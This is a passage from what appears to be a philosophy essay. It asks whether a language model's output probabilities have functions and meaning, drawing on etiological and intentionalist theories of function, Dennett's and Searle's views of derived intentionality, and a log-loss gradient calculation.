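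It is fair to ask why facts about an item's ancestors should determine what it ought to do. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, reports that the etiological theory has near-consensus support but concludes that it can't provide the strong purposes and norms it is supposed to. Millikan claims less for her norms. She calls a term normative if it gives a measure that things can depart from, and she points out that even an average does that. A heart that doesn't pump departs from the standard set by its ancestors, but this doesn't settle whether it would be good for it to pump. Similarly, a history of selection could give the 0.9 a standard it could fail to meet, which the marble in the bowl lacked, without giving anyone a reason to care whether it met that standard.

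Many people also find one consequence of Millikan's theory hard to believe. Suppose scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would beat and its eyes would guide it around the room, but neither would have a function, because neither would have a history of selection. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network. If the trained network output 0.7, the accidental one would too, but its 0.7 wouldn't be supposed to match anything.

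Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the features people use to recognize gold but isn't gold. She wants to identify what functions are, as chemists identified water as H₂O, and she doesn't think such a definition has to fit every judgment about imaginary cases. This is a good defence if hearts, can openers and words have a single phenomenon in common, but someone who doubts that has less reason to dismiss the double as a counterexample.

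Karen Neander defended a similar theory as an analysis of the concept of function. She held that a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Wings, for example, have the function of working as airfoils. But she treated artifacts differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains. On her view, natural selection favours a trait only for effects it has already had, while a designer can select something for an effect that nothing has had yet. The designer only needs to believe or hope that it will have that effect.

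### Plates, phonographs and Basset Hounds

Beth Preston doesn't think artifacts need this separate treatment. On her account, plates have the proper function of holding food because people have kept making them for that effect. Catching water under a potted plant is only what Preston calls a system function of a plate, which comes from its present role, as on Cummins's theory. *Doing Things with Things* gives the example of gardeners who trap slugs with saucers of beer. The beer functions as bait, but its proper function is still to be a drink.

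One might object that people make plates because they intend to eat from them, so the intention explains the plates' function. Preston accepts that intentions play a part in the copying, but points out that people acquire them from a culture that already has plates. Plates and the intentions to make them spread together, so she sees no point in asking which came first. The philosopher Crawford Elder similarly argued that when an artisan makes a familiar kind of thing, a long history of successful copies shapes the artisan's movements, largely independently of the artisan's will. An engineer who uses log loss because everyone else does fits this description well.

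Eaton argues more directly that makers' intentions can't be the source of function. She says a maker's goal could pass into an inanimate object only by something like magic. This isn't a strong argument, because a history of selection doesn't pass into the object either, and two physically identical forks could have different histories. An intentionalist needs only a relation between the object and its maker, and De Ridder's point that functions are always relational applies to both kinds of theory.

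Her examples are more persuasive. When Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, he wanted it for dictation, recording the last words of the dying and several other purposes, and gave little thought to music. But people wanted music. Manufacturers tried discs made of hard rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl, and they kept the changes that suited music. Playing music became the phonograph's function even though Edison had resisted that use.

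Eaton uses animal breeding to connect organs with artifacts. Basset Hounds have long ears because breeders wanted dogs that could track small game, and the ears trap scent. In the United States hardly anyone still hunts with Bassets, but breeders keep the ears long because people find them cute. On Eaton's account, the function of the ears has changed even though their shape hasn't. Because functions can change in this way, some selection theorists count only recent selection. Eaton thinks breeding differs from natural selection only in degree, so the ears can get their function from selection even though breeders have purposes in mind. She argues that artifacts get their functions in the same way, because people keep and copy the ones that serve them best.

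These examples show that the inventor's intention isn't decisive, but not that intentions are irrelevant. Eaton measures an artifact's success by whether people value what it does, and an intentionalist who counts the intentions of users and later manufacturers could accept everything she says about the phonograph. The theories differ more clearly over effects that nobody intends. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity, although nobody in the group carves poles for that reason. If the group keeps carving them because of this effect, an etiological theory can count it as a function, unlike a theory based only on intentions.

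### How a product gets a function from its producer

Makers' intentions can still give an item Millikan's other kind of function, a derived proper function. An item has one if something with a function of its own produced the item as a means of performing that function. Her favourite example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The brown has no history of selection, but the mechanism that produced it was selected because earlier mechanisms of its kind hid chameleons by matching their skin to their surroundings. So the mechanism has the function of hiding this chameleon by turning it brown, and the brown gets the function of hiding the chameleon. If the mechanism goes wrong and produces green, the green still has the function of hiding the chameleon but fails to perform it.

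Similarly, Millikan thinks an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended, and that this function ultimately comes from evolution. Suppose a woman intends to make a can opener. Her intention has the function of producing something that opens cans, so the thing she makes inherits the function of opening cans, even if its design is completely new and it doesn't work.

So Millikan agrees with intentionalists that a maker can give a new artifact its function. But she can also explain why the maker's intention can do this, whereas intentionalists usually take it for granted.

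Philosophers disagree about whether the explanation succeeds. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends it as a way to give functions to new traits that develop during an animal's life. Justin Garson prefers to extend the selection theory differently, but concedes that Millikan's notion might work. Preston thinks the notion of derived functions is confused. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) grants that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have proper functions, but denies that these functions are all that makes intentions purposeful. If that is right, the can opener is still for opening cans, but selection doesn't fully explain the purpose behind it.

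Derived functions could apply to a language model even if nothing in its training counts as selection. Suppose an engineer wants accurate probabilities and writes a training program to get them. Her intention gives the program the function of producing a network that predicts accurately. The network derives from the program the function of predicting accurately, and the 0.7 derives from the network the function of matching a frequency. If she wanted only answers that please customers, the same steps would give the 0.7 the function of helping to please them.

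An item can also have both a direct function and a derived one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these usually coincide, as when someone makes an ordinary can opener by copying earlier ones and intends it to open cans. But they can conflict. Suppose a theatre needs a prop for a scene in which an actor struggles to open a can. The prop maker copies the handle, wheel and blade of an ordinary can opener, a design that survives because it opens cans, but she intends her copy to jam. The prop then has the direct function of opening cans and the derived function of not opening one. If it opens the can on stage, it performs its direct function but fails to perform its derived one.

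If training gives a language model's outputs a lineage of the right kind, they could likewise have the direct function of matching frequencies and a derived function of pleasing customers. Millikan chose the word "proper" for its older sense of "one's own", and both would be proper functions of the outputs, even though one came from the makers. On her view, then, it is a mistake to assume that the function must belong to either the makers or the model but not both. An overconfident 0.9 could therefore fail at one function while performing the other, and there may be no single answer to whether it has failed.

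### The first of its kind

Preston accepts direct proper functions but not derived ones, so she can't explain the first zipper as Millikan does. This problem was central to her 2003 exchange with Vermaas and Houkes. They had sorted theories into those based on reproduction without intentions and those based on intentions without reproduction. They argued that reproduction theories fail one of their four tests, the one about novel artifacts, and that only an intentionalist theory can pass all four.

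Preston's reply, *Of marigold beer*, applied their tests to intentionalist theories and argued that these theories fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. If she is right, neither type of theory passes every test, and the tests themselves may be inconsistent. Philosophers may then have to give up either the distinction between proper and accidental functions or the requirement that novel artifacts have the right functions. Preston recommended giving up the requirement, because this preserves the social side of artifact function.

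Passing one of the two tests makes the other harder to pass. If the first zipper already has a proper function, something must have given it that function before it had any history, and the inventor's intention is the obvious candidate. But a gardener who puts out beer for slugs also has an intention, so an intentionalist has to explain why the inventor's intention creates a proper function and the gardener's doesn't. Houkes and Vermaas appeal to socially established plans, but when the first zipper is made, nobody has yet established a plan for using it. They can still appeal to the inventor's standing as a recognized designer, though it seems odd for an amateur's zipper to have a different sort of function from a professional's.

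Preston's choice has a drawback too. On her account, a working prototype of a zipper can have a system function, since it holds a coat closed the first time someone uses it. A prototype that doesn't work has no function of either kind, so it can't malfunction. That sounds wrong, because an inventor whose first zipper keeps springing open will complain that it isn't doing what it's supposed to do. Preston could reply that the zipper isn't doing what the inventor hoped, and that this is all the inventor needs to know to fix it. The reply seems reasonable for the inventor's practical purposes, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the zipper itself fails to meet a standard.

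The problem is also smaller than it looks, because few inventions are new in every part. Eaton notes that Edison built on earlier machines, including one that could record sound but not play it back. A network of a new design usually has a softmax step, which engineers have copied from earlier networks because it turned raw scores into probabilities. On Preston's theory, softmax can therefore have a proper function even in the first network of that design. The trained weights are a harder case, because this copying doesn't explain why they have their particular values.

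### Charms and other things that never worked

People have copied fertility charms for centuries, although no charm has made anyone fertile. If a direct function requires past success, these charms can't have the direct function of ensuring fertility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a worse problem for selection theories than the failed prototype, because ineffective medicines, amulets and religious objects are so common. Artiga adds the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to about one part in 10⁴⁰⁰. Scientists who complain that it doesn't treat illness seem to assume that treating illness is its function.

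Millikan can reply that a charm gets its function from its maker's intention, which works if the maker believes in the charm. But Preston points out that people sometimes copy such objects out of tradition or deference to authority, without intending the supposed effect or believing in it. A charm made that way might not get a function from its maker's intention. Artiga answers that the intention doesn't have to explain why people copied the charm, so a user who wears it for fertility can give it that function.

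A selection theorist could instead look for an effect that charms really have. Perhaps they comfort their owners, and people copy them for that reason. This may well explain why charms are so common, but it has the surprising result that their function is to comfort. A charm that comforted a childless couple for thirty years would then have worked perfectly, though the couple would probably say that it hadn't.

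The remaining option is to deny that charms have functions. This is consistent but hard to believe, since people have long made charms for a purpose.

The same problem could arise for an AI product. Suppose a company displays a confidence figure beside each of its chatbot's answers. The figures have never matched how often the answers are right, but customers find them reassuring, and other companies copy the feature for that reason. On a selection theory, the figures then have the direct function of reassuring customers. They could still have a derived function of being accurate if someone intended them to be. But they would have a direct function of being accurate only if earlier figures had been accurate often enough for their accuracy to explain why people kept them, and it wouldn't be enough that everyone believed they were accurate.

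### Keeping both sources

Artiga's dual-aspect theory tries to accommodate inventions, charms and totem poles without giving artifacts two kinds of function. His paradigm cases combine copying because of an effect with the intention of an agent who controls the item. Either of these is probably enough for a function, but a function with only one is marginal, in the way that a penguin is a less typical bird. Artiga's own examples fit the theory as follows:

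| Object and effect | Have people copied such things because of the effect? | Does anyone intend the effect? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer: driving nails | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
| Amulet: warding off the evil eye | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| Totem pole: strengthening a group | Yes | No | Marginal function |
| Rock: blocking the wind | No | No | No function |

Because of the control requirement, a person can't give an object a function just by thinking it has one. Nobody can make the Eiffel Tower a bird's nest, for example, just by deciding that it is one. But Artiga understands control broadly. Moving an object can be enough, and so can deliberately leaving it alone, as when someone decides not to cut down a plant so that it will annoy an allergic neighbour.

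Artiga also sets a weaker condition on copying than Millikan does. Her later account requires competitors, but he thinks an umbrella would have the same function even if it were the only model that had ever existed. For him, it is enough that people keep making umbrellas because umbrellas keep off the rain.

Artiga claims that his theory is simpler than Millikan's. On her theory, an umbrella has both a direct and a derived function of keeping off the rain, while on his it has one function with two aspects. But this advantage disappears when the two aspects don't coincide. The theatre's can opener would still have two functions on Artiga's theory, both marginal, and the theory doesn't determine which is more important.

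The theory has to account for the fact that a language model's designers chose a process and let it produce the design. An engineer who leaves the weights to gradient descent still has control in Artiga's sense, since she can retrain the network, discard it or deliberately leave it as it is. She doesn't need to understand the weights. The intentional aspect depends on what she makes the network for, so a network she makes to give accurate probabilities satisfies it. Dog breeders similarly choose which dogs mate without designing their puppies' ears.

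The reproductive aspect depends on what happened to networks of that type. If a company copies a trained network onto a thousand servers because its probabilities are accurate, the copying seems to be the right sort of reproduction, even if nothing during training was. Accuracy would then be a paradigm function of the network. If instead the engineer wants only a chatbot that people enjoy, and the company copies the network only because people enjoy it, accuracy satisfies neither aspect unless training itself counts as a kind of reproduction. If training does count, accuracy is a marginal function, like the totem pole's effect on the group.

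The patterns inside the network are closer to the totem pole, because the engineer doesn't know about them and so can't intend a particular function for them. On Artiga's theory, any functions they have through copying alone are marginal. He notes that in such cases people lack the special knowledge they usually have of an artifact's function, so the engineer would have to discover what the patterns are for, as a biologist does with an unfamiliar organ.

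## Derived and original intentionality

An engineer could discover what a network's internal patterns are for and still not know whether they are about anything. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't about blood. If the 0.7 is supposed to be accurate, it must be about something, and some philosophers think that only people can give it that meaning, as they do for ink marks on a page.

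### Aboutness and error

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. In *Intentionality* (1987), Dennett and Haugeland trace the word to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Beliefs, hopes, maps and sentences all have intentionality, not just intentions. A film about Paris has it too, though the city itself does not.

Aboutness is unlike most relations. A cup can only be on a table that exists, but a child's belief can be about Santa Claus, who doesn't. If Jones is secretly the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler. But a woman can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

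Beliefs can also be false, and causes alone don't explain how. Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, gave the example of a doorbell. It rings when someone presses the button, but a short circuit can also ring it. If we describe only what causes the ringing, no ring is false, because every ring correctly indicates that there is either a visitor or a short circuit. To call a ring a false alarm, we have to claim that the bell's function is to indicate visitors.

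Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain error in this way for minds as well as doorbells. They hold that what a state is about depends on what some part of the system is for. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses the standard example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Evolution gave the frog's eyes, brain and tongue the function of catching flies, so the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Having a function isn't enough for being about something, since hearts have a function but aren't about anything. Grindrod notes that Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics, also requires the system to perform its function by using internal states that map onto states of the world.

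If content depends on function, a derived function seems to give only derived content. Suppose the 0.7 has the function of matching a frequency only because engineers want it to. Then it seems to be about that frequency only because of the engineers, just as a fuel gauge's needle is about the fuel only because car makers want drivers to know how much is left.

### Why machines seem to borrow their meaning

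The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sets out the usual view that a book's sentences have derived intentionality, which comes from the states of mind of writers and readers. Those states of mind are supposed to have original intentionality, which doesn't come from anything else that is about something.

Haugeland had discussed this distinction before he wrote with Dennett. Together they present the case for extending it to computers, although they end up opposing that extension. Suppose someone puts an encyclopedia into a computer so that people can type questions and get answers. A naive user might think somebody was inside, but the system is still a tool, and its only goal, to answer correctly, was given to it by people. A chess computer seems more independent because it tries to beat its user. Some of its internal states represent the position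 on the board, and others represent possible moves. Yet it, too, seems to be only a tool or a toy, so the aboutness of these states seems to come from its makers.

Dennett and Haugeland remark that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument, which seems fair. The chess computer can do more than the encyclopedia, but the reason given for calling its meaning derived is the same, that people made it for their own purposes. The examples don't explain why a machine that could do far more would still have only derived meaning.

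Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that human and animal intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain, and that running a program is never enough to produce it. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. The man follows the rules so well that people outside think the answers come from a Chinese speaker. He is running the program, but he has no idea what the characters are about. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't come to know what they are about by running the program either.

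A network that outputs 0.7 is likewise doing arithmetic, and the arithmetic would be the same if the number stood for a temperature. On Searle's view, if the number is about a frequency, that is because people treat it as one.

### A vending machine moves to Panama

Dennett's reply starts with a simple device, the quarter detector in an American drinks machine, which he calls a two-bitser. When a customer puts in a quarter, the device goes into a state he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put the device into state Q. Nothing physical determines whether it is a quarter detector that sometimes makes mistakes or a quarter-or-disc detector that never does. It is a quarter detector because its designers, owners and users want it to be one.

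Now suppose the device ends up in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as U.S. quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish them. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the device into the same physical state as a U.S. quarter does. In Panama, however, accepting the quarter-balboa is correct and accepting the U.S. quarter is a mistake. The state now has a different meaning, even though the device works exactly as it did before.

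Dennett agrees with Millikan that the timing of the change depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it correctly detects the first one it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, though the owners may soon notice that the device is useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas. Similarly, if an American phone company starts selling a keyboard in Scotland, a probability of 0.9 from the keyboard's language model that matched American typing may become an error as soon as the company wants the model to predict what Scots type.

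Searle and most of his allies could accept all this, because they think a vending machine's states have only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett about cases where the traveller is a person. Suppose another planet is just like Earth, except that it has schmorses instead of horses, and only trained biologists with special equipment can tell the two apart. Someone takes a man called Jones there without his knowledge, and Jones sees a schmorse. Does he falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or truly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about this, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact once we have said everything we can about what Jones's states are for.

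### A robot with a sleeping owner

Dennett then makes the machine much more capable. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for four hundred years. She could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a motorway there. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

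Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger, and decide when to cooperate with the robots that other sleepers have built. It will set intermediate goals, some of which could take a century to pursue. It may also go badly wrong, for example if another robot persuades it to give up its mission. To plan well, it would need to monitor its own internal states, so it could tell us what it took them to mean. Dennett thinks we would have to treat its opinion as good evidence of what they mean, whereas a vending machine has no opinion for us to consider.

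Anyone who thinks that artifacts can have only derived intentionality must still say that the robot doesn't really plan or decide, because its apparent aims all come from the sleeper's wish to survive. But the biologist Richard Dawkins similarly described people as machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. People have also adopted aims that can conflict with preserving those genes. Dennett therefore argues that if the robot's aims are derived because it was designed, human aims are derived too, from natural selection.

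Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, calls Dennett's strategy surprising. Most people who want to put machines on a level with minds argue that a computer's intentionality isn't derived, but Dennett accepts that it is and says that ours is too. Nanay points out one advantage of this argument, which is that it doesn't depend on what any actual computer can do.

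Dretske proposed a position between the two sides. He told Dennett that people could build an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. In his view, the functions that engineers plan for a machine are only assigned to it. But if the machine then learns from its surroundings, its states can acquire natural functions, and with them a meaning that doesn't come from the engineers. The idea is promising for anyone who thinks training could make accuracy a function of the model's outputs, since engineers don't plan the weights.

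The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between a learning period, in which a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period in which the state can be mistaken. He doubted that learning ends so sharply. Language models do have roughly such a line, because engineers can stop training and fix the weights. But the account would then oddly imply that an overconfident 0.9 was a mistake the day after training ended and not the day before, even though the training program had penalized such outputs from the beginning.

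Dennett objected that if learning during a lifetime can give a state its meaning, selection over many generations should be able to do the same for states that an animal is born with. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything about rivals. Dretske was willing to say that there are no innate beliefs, but that seems a lot to give up to preserve a special role for learning.

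### Does natural selection have any intentionality to lend?

The obvious reply to Dennett is that a thing can derive aboutness only from something that already has it. The robot can derive its aims from its owner because she has aims. Natural selection has no aims, foresight or thoughts, so human thoughts have nothing to derive their aboutness from. If original intentionality is aboutness that doesn't come from any other aboutness, then human thoughts have it, even though evolution produced human brains.

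Dennett accepts that natural selection doesn't represent anything. But he thinks it is sensitive to reasons, because it favoured hearts because they pump, not because they thump. He is willing to call this sensitivity intentionality, and says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. He thinks it is an advantage that derived intentionality traces back to something mindless, since otherwise we would have to explain where the first mind got its meaning.

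This is a good answer to how aboutness could begin, but it doesn't show that human aboutness is derived. If natural selection isn't about anything, aboutness began with organisms, and theirs is original. If favouring hearts because they pump blood is enough to make natural selection about something, its aboutness is still very different from that of the robot's owner, who can think of the year 2401. As Nanay says, most biologists would be scandalized by the idea that natural selection has intentionality.

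Nanay nevertheless thinks that Dennett needn't worry about natural selection's lack of a plan. On Nanay's reading, Dennett needs only to show that natural selection explains human intentionality in the same way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. This seems too generous, because Nanay also says that an outside explanation is necessary but not sufficient for derived intentionality, and natural selection may lack whatever else is required. A programmer's thoughts about chess help to explain why the computer's states are about chess and not some other game, whereas nothing in the evolution of frogs was already about flies.

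Nanay's own worry is that natural selection may not explain why organisms have their traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a brother and a sister, and only the sister has a useful new trait. The brother dies young, but the sister survives and passes the trait on to her daughter. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that mutation and inheritance fully explain why the daughter has the trait, because she would have inherited it whether or not her uncle had died. Neander replied that selection can help explain traits when its effects build up over generations. Nanay also concedes that Dennett wouldn't need natural selection to explain any one person's intentionality if it explained why intentionality is common among people. So Dennett's premise is controversial, but this worry doesn't refute it.

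The abstract of *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) lists four conclusions that Dennett seems to want, and the paper argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of them are that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between derived and original intentionality. These two seem incompatible, because it makes no sense to say that humans have only one kind if there is no distinction between the kinds.

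But the rejoinder also limits how Dennett's opponents can argue about trained networks. If human thoughts have original intentionality, then a mindless process produced things that are about something. Anyone who accepts this can't deny that training could give a network original intentionality merely because gradient descent has no thoughts. They have to point to some other difference, and the most obvious one is that people set up the training for their own purposes.

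### Where aboutness comes from and what it depends on

Whether that difference matters depends on the distinction between original and intrinsic intentionality, which the two sides often blur. Original intentionality is aboutness that was not caused by any other aboutness, while intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The philosopher André Van Moer complains that many philosophers confuse the two, and that the literature has no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality".

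Suppose shepherds spent centuries breeding guard dogs to fear wolves. The shepherds' thoughts about wolves helped cause the dogs' fear, so the fear may not count as original. But when a dog on a hillside smells a wolf and is afraid, its fear is about the wolf whether or not any shepherd ever learns of it. Even if the shepherds forgot why they bred such dogs, or came to believe that the dogs were afraid of ghosts, the fear would still be about wolves.

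Taken literally, the definition of original intentionality is also very demanding. A child who hears about Paris from a teacher has thoughts of Paris that the teacher's thoughts helped to bring about. Those thoughts are clearly still the child's own, and they remain about Paris whatever the teacher later says.

If something is about Paris only because people interpret it that way, its aboutness comes partly from their thoughts, so it can't be original. But intentionality can be intrinsic without being original, as the dog's fear seems to be. Van Moer adds that one thing's intentionality can be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. If a police dog barks at a scent, the bark might express the dog's recognition of the scent, while only the handler takes the bark to mean that there are drugs in the suitcase.

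Dennett's robot example is about where aims come from, while his vending machine example is about whether meaning depends on interpretation. The robot has its aims because of its owner's aims, and Dennett thinks something similar happened to us. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that what people think depends on how anyone interprets them. The vending machine's state changes meaning when its owners change their minds about what it is for, and Dennett claims, in discussing Jones, that human thoughts have no firmer meaning than this. Anyone who wants to defend intrinsic intentionality has to answer the argument about Jones but can accept the one about the robot.

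Searle's case doesn't rest on origins. He allowed that someone could create intentionality artificially by building a machine with the same causal powers as a brain. Such a machine would have thoughts only because engineers had planned it, but those thoughts wouldn't depend on the engineers' interpretation. So if Searle denies that the sleeper's robot has real aims, his reason has to be that it merely runs a program, not that someone designed it. Whether he is right about programs is an open question, and the sleeper's wish to survive doesn't help to answer it.

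If she died in her capsule in 2100 and everyone else who knew about the robot was dead, the robot would still detect floods and move to higher ground. If its flood signal was about floods only because of her purposes, it is hard to say whether the signal would have lost its meaning, but her death would make no difference if the signal was about floods because of how the robot used it to stay safe.

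People's choice of log loss therefore matters less for the 0.7 than it first seemed. It probably does mean that the number's aboutness, if it has any, isn't original. But whether that aboutness could be intrinsic depends partly on which theory of function is right. On an intentionalist theory, the number would be about a frequency only while people had a suitable purpose for it, like the state of the vending machine. On a selection theory, its function would depend on its history, however people interpreted it. If training gave the number the function of matching a frequency, and if functions of that sort fix content, the 0.7 would be about a frequency even if nobody ever looked at it.

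### What a model's words mean

Most philosophical discussion of aboutness in language models concerns their words, which are easier to discuss than their probabilities because people read them. When a model writes "Paris is in France", does the sentence mean anything, or do readers only find meaning in it? Grindrod recalls an ant that happens to trace a sentence about Nero in the sand, and a parrot that has learned to make the sound of it. Neither animal has used the sentence meaningfully, and sceptics think the same is true of language models and the sentences they produce.

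Grindrod thinks the sceptics go wrong by looking for the sort of meaning that thoughts have. A model that has only learned to predict text probably doesn't have states with that sort of meaning, in Grindrod's view, because the task concerns only which words follow which. Engineers could train a network on an invented language whose symbols referred to nothing, and it would predict them perfectly well. (Other philosophers argue that later training, or even the prompt, can give a model's states content of their own.)

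But words don't need to get their meaning from the thoughts of whoever says or writes them. People have long used "Paris" to refer to the city, and a speaker who picks up the word can refer to Paris without having been there. Grindrod argues that linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists, and that a model's outputs can be meaningful because of their relation to that language. On one version of this view, based on Gareth Evans's account of naming, a model can use "Paris" meaningfully but can't be what Evans called a producer, which is roughly someone whose own dealings with the city help keep the name attached to it.

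One might object that the parrot's sentence is also in English. Grindrod answers sceptics partly by arguing that models respond to much more than the shapes of words. A network represents words as lists of numbers, which researchers can treat as positions in a space. In one well-known case, the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled these words as masculine or feminine in the training text. This suggests that a network's use of "queen" is sensitive to part of the word's meaning, though it doesn't prove that the network knows what a queen is. We have no reason to think that the parrot's use of words is sensitive to their meaning in this way.

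*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives a different explanation, based on what designers intend. It replies to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argued that a model inherits the reference of a name from the people who wrote its training text. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because they learned the name from others who used it to refer to him. The paper replies that a model doesn't pick up names this way, since training uses the text only as data about word sequences. A researcher wouldn't inherit any of Kant's meanings by counting how often "and" occurs in his work.

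On this account, a model's sentences have meaning and can be true because its makers designed it to produce true answers. A thermostat can display a true sentence, such as "The temperature is 70.3 F", although it has no intentions. Similarly, a father and son, both called Samuel, may share an email account and get automatic messages from the same bank. Each message refers to only one of them, even if no employee was thinking of either man when the computer sent it.

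The paper supports its description of training as learning from word sequences partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. Those answers are weak evidence, but the description doesn't depend on them. A more serious difficulty is that people want more from a chatbot than true answers. If someone asks for a limerick about a bishop who marries a walrus, the designers don't intend the result to be true, yet "walrus" still means walrus. The word would also have its usual meaning in the output of a base model that a student trained just to see the program run. Grindrod's appeal to an existing language explains these cases more easily. The two accounts still partly agree, because *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also accepts that a model's sentences owe their meaning partly to the people who wrote the training text. An accidental duplicate of the model, with no training on human writing, wouldn't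 be telling anyone the truth.

### Why word meaning leaves the probabilities open

Suppose two language models complete "The cat sat on the" by sampling a word. One gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.2, but both draw "mat". The two sentences mean the same thing, and both are true if the cat sat on the mat. At most one of the probabilities matches how often "mat" follows such text. So an account of what the word means isn't enough to determine whether either probability is supposed to match that frequency.

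Grindrod's argument leaves this open because English speakers have a practice of calling mats "mats", but no practice that determines how probable a network should make the word. They had used the word for centuries before anyone built a softmax step. The probabilities aren't words in the sentence, and readers can understand the sentence without knowing that a network computed them.

The argument from design intention comes closer to succeeding, since designers can have intentions for numbers as well as for words. But the intention it describes is for the model to produce true and relevant sentences. Any function the probabilities get from that intention is to help produce such sentences. In the chatbot that answers yes or no, an overconfident 0.9 did that better than an accurate 0.7. To give the 0.7 the function of being accurate, the designers would need a further intention about the probabilities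 themselves, as the keyboard's developers have.

The thermostat makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the number on its display is both part of the sentence and the measurement that is supposed to be accurate. A chatbot comes closest to this when it writes "I'm 70% sure that it will rain". The "70%" is part of the sentence, and English determines what it means, but that doesn't give the network's own probabilities an accuracy function. The network might have given the token "70" a probability of 0.2, which would have concerned which token to write next, not the chance of rain.

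## Whether training gives a network functions of its own

If neither English nor the designers' purposes determine what a network's output of 0.7 should match, only training could give that output a function. Engineers choose the loss and the training text, but nobody chooses the 0.7. A short calculation shows how a network arrives at it.

### Where the corrections cancel

Write z(x) for the raw score of token x and q(x) for the probability that softmax gives it. If token k comes next in the training text, the log loss is

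−ln q(k) = −z(k) + ln Σ e^z(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent needs the slope of this loss with respect to each raw score. The first term has a slope of −1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. The second has a slope of e^z(x) divided by the sum, which is just q(x). The total slope is therefore q(x) − 1 for the token that occurred and q(x) for each of the others. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it pushes the raw score of the token that occurred up in proportion to 1 − q, and every other raw score down in proportion to its own q.

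Suppose a network gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 after a certain kind of text, but "mat" follows such text 70% of the time. The push is 0.1 upward when "mat" occurs and 0.9 downward when it doesn't, so the average is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, or 0.2 downward. In general, the average push is the true frequency minus the network's probability, so it is zero only when the two match.

The table compares this with the linear score, which equals the probability assigned to the token that occurred. The example has only two tokens, one with a true frequency of 0.7.

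| Stated probability | Average push under log loss | Average push under the linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 up | 0.100 up |
| 0.7 | none | 0.084 up |
| 0.9 | 0.2 down | 0.036 up |

Under the linear score, training would keep raising the network's output past 0.7 towards 1. Gradient descent therefore makes outputs match frequencies only when it uses a suitable score, such as log loss.

At each step the training program has only the one token that came next, so no single correction contains the number 0.7. The output settles at 0.7 because the upward and downward pushes balance there. If engineers changed the text so that "mat" followed 80% of the time, the balance would move to 0.8. It is therefore fair to say that the output settles at a value because that value matches the frequency.

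Real networks are messier, because the same weights affect the outputs for many texts. If "mat" follows one kind of text 90% of the time and another, equally common kind 50% of the time, a network that can't tell the two kinds apart will learn to give "mat" a probability of 0.7 after both. Training can also leave an overconfident 0.9 in place because any change to the weights that corrected it would worsen other predictions by as much.

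### Why settling isn't enough

This satisfies Wright's formula for a function. The output is 0.7 because 0.7 matches the frequency, and the match is a consequence of the output being 0.7.

But a cup of coffee also satisfies the formula. Hot coffee cools at a rate roughly proportional to the gap between its temperature and the room's, just as the average push on a raw score is proportional to the gap between the probability and the frequency. Once the coffee reaches room temperature, it stays there because its temperature matches the room's. Yet nobody thinks that matching the room is the function of the coffee's temperature, or that hot coffee is failing at something.

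In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) concludes from similar counterexamples that Wright's formula lets any self-perpetuating process create functions. Millikan and Neander require selection, so on their theories the coffee can't have a function, and the network can have one only if training, unlike cooling, is a form of selection.

### One network and no rivals

Selection usually involves several variants, some of which do better than others. Gradient descent changes only one set of weights, so when a network's output falls from 0.9 to 0.8, there is no second network that stayed at 0.9 and did worse.

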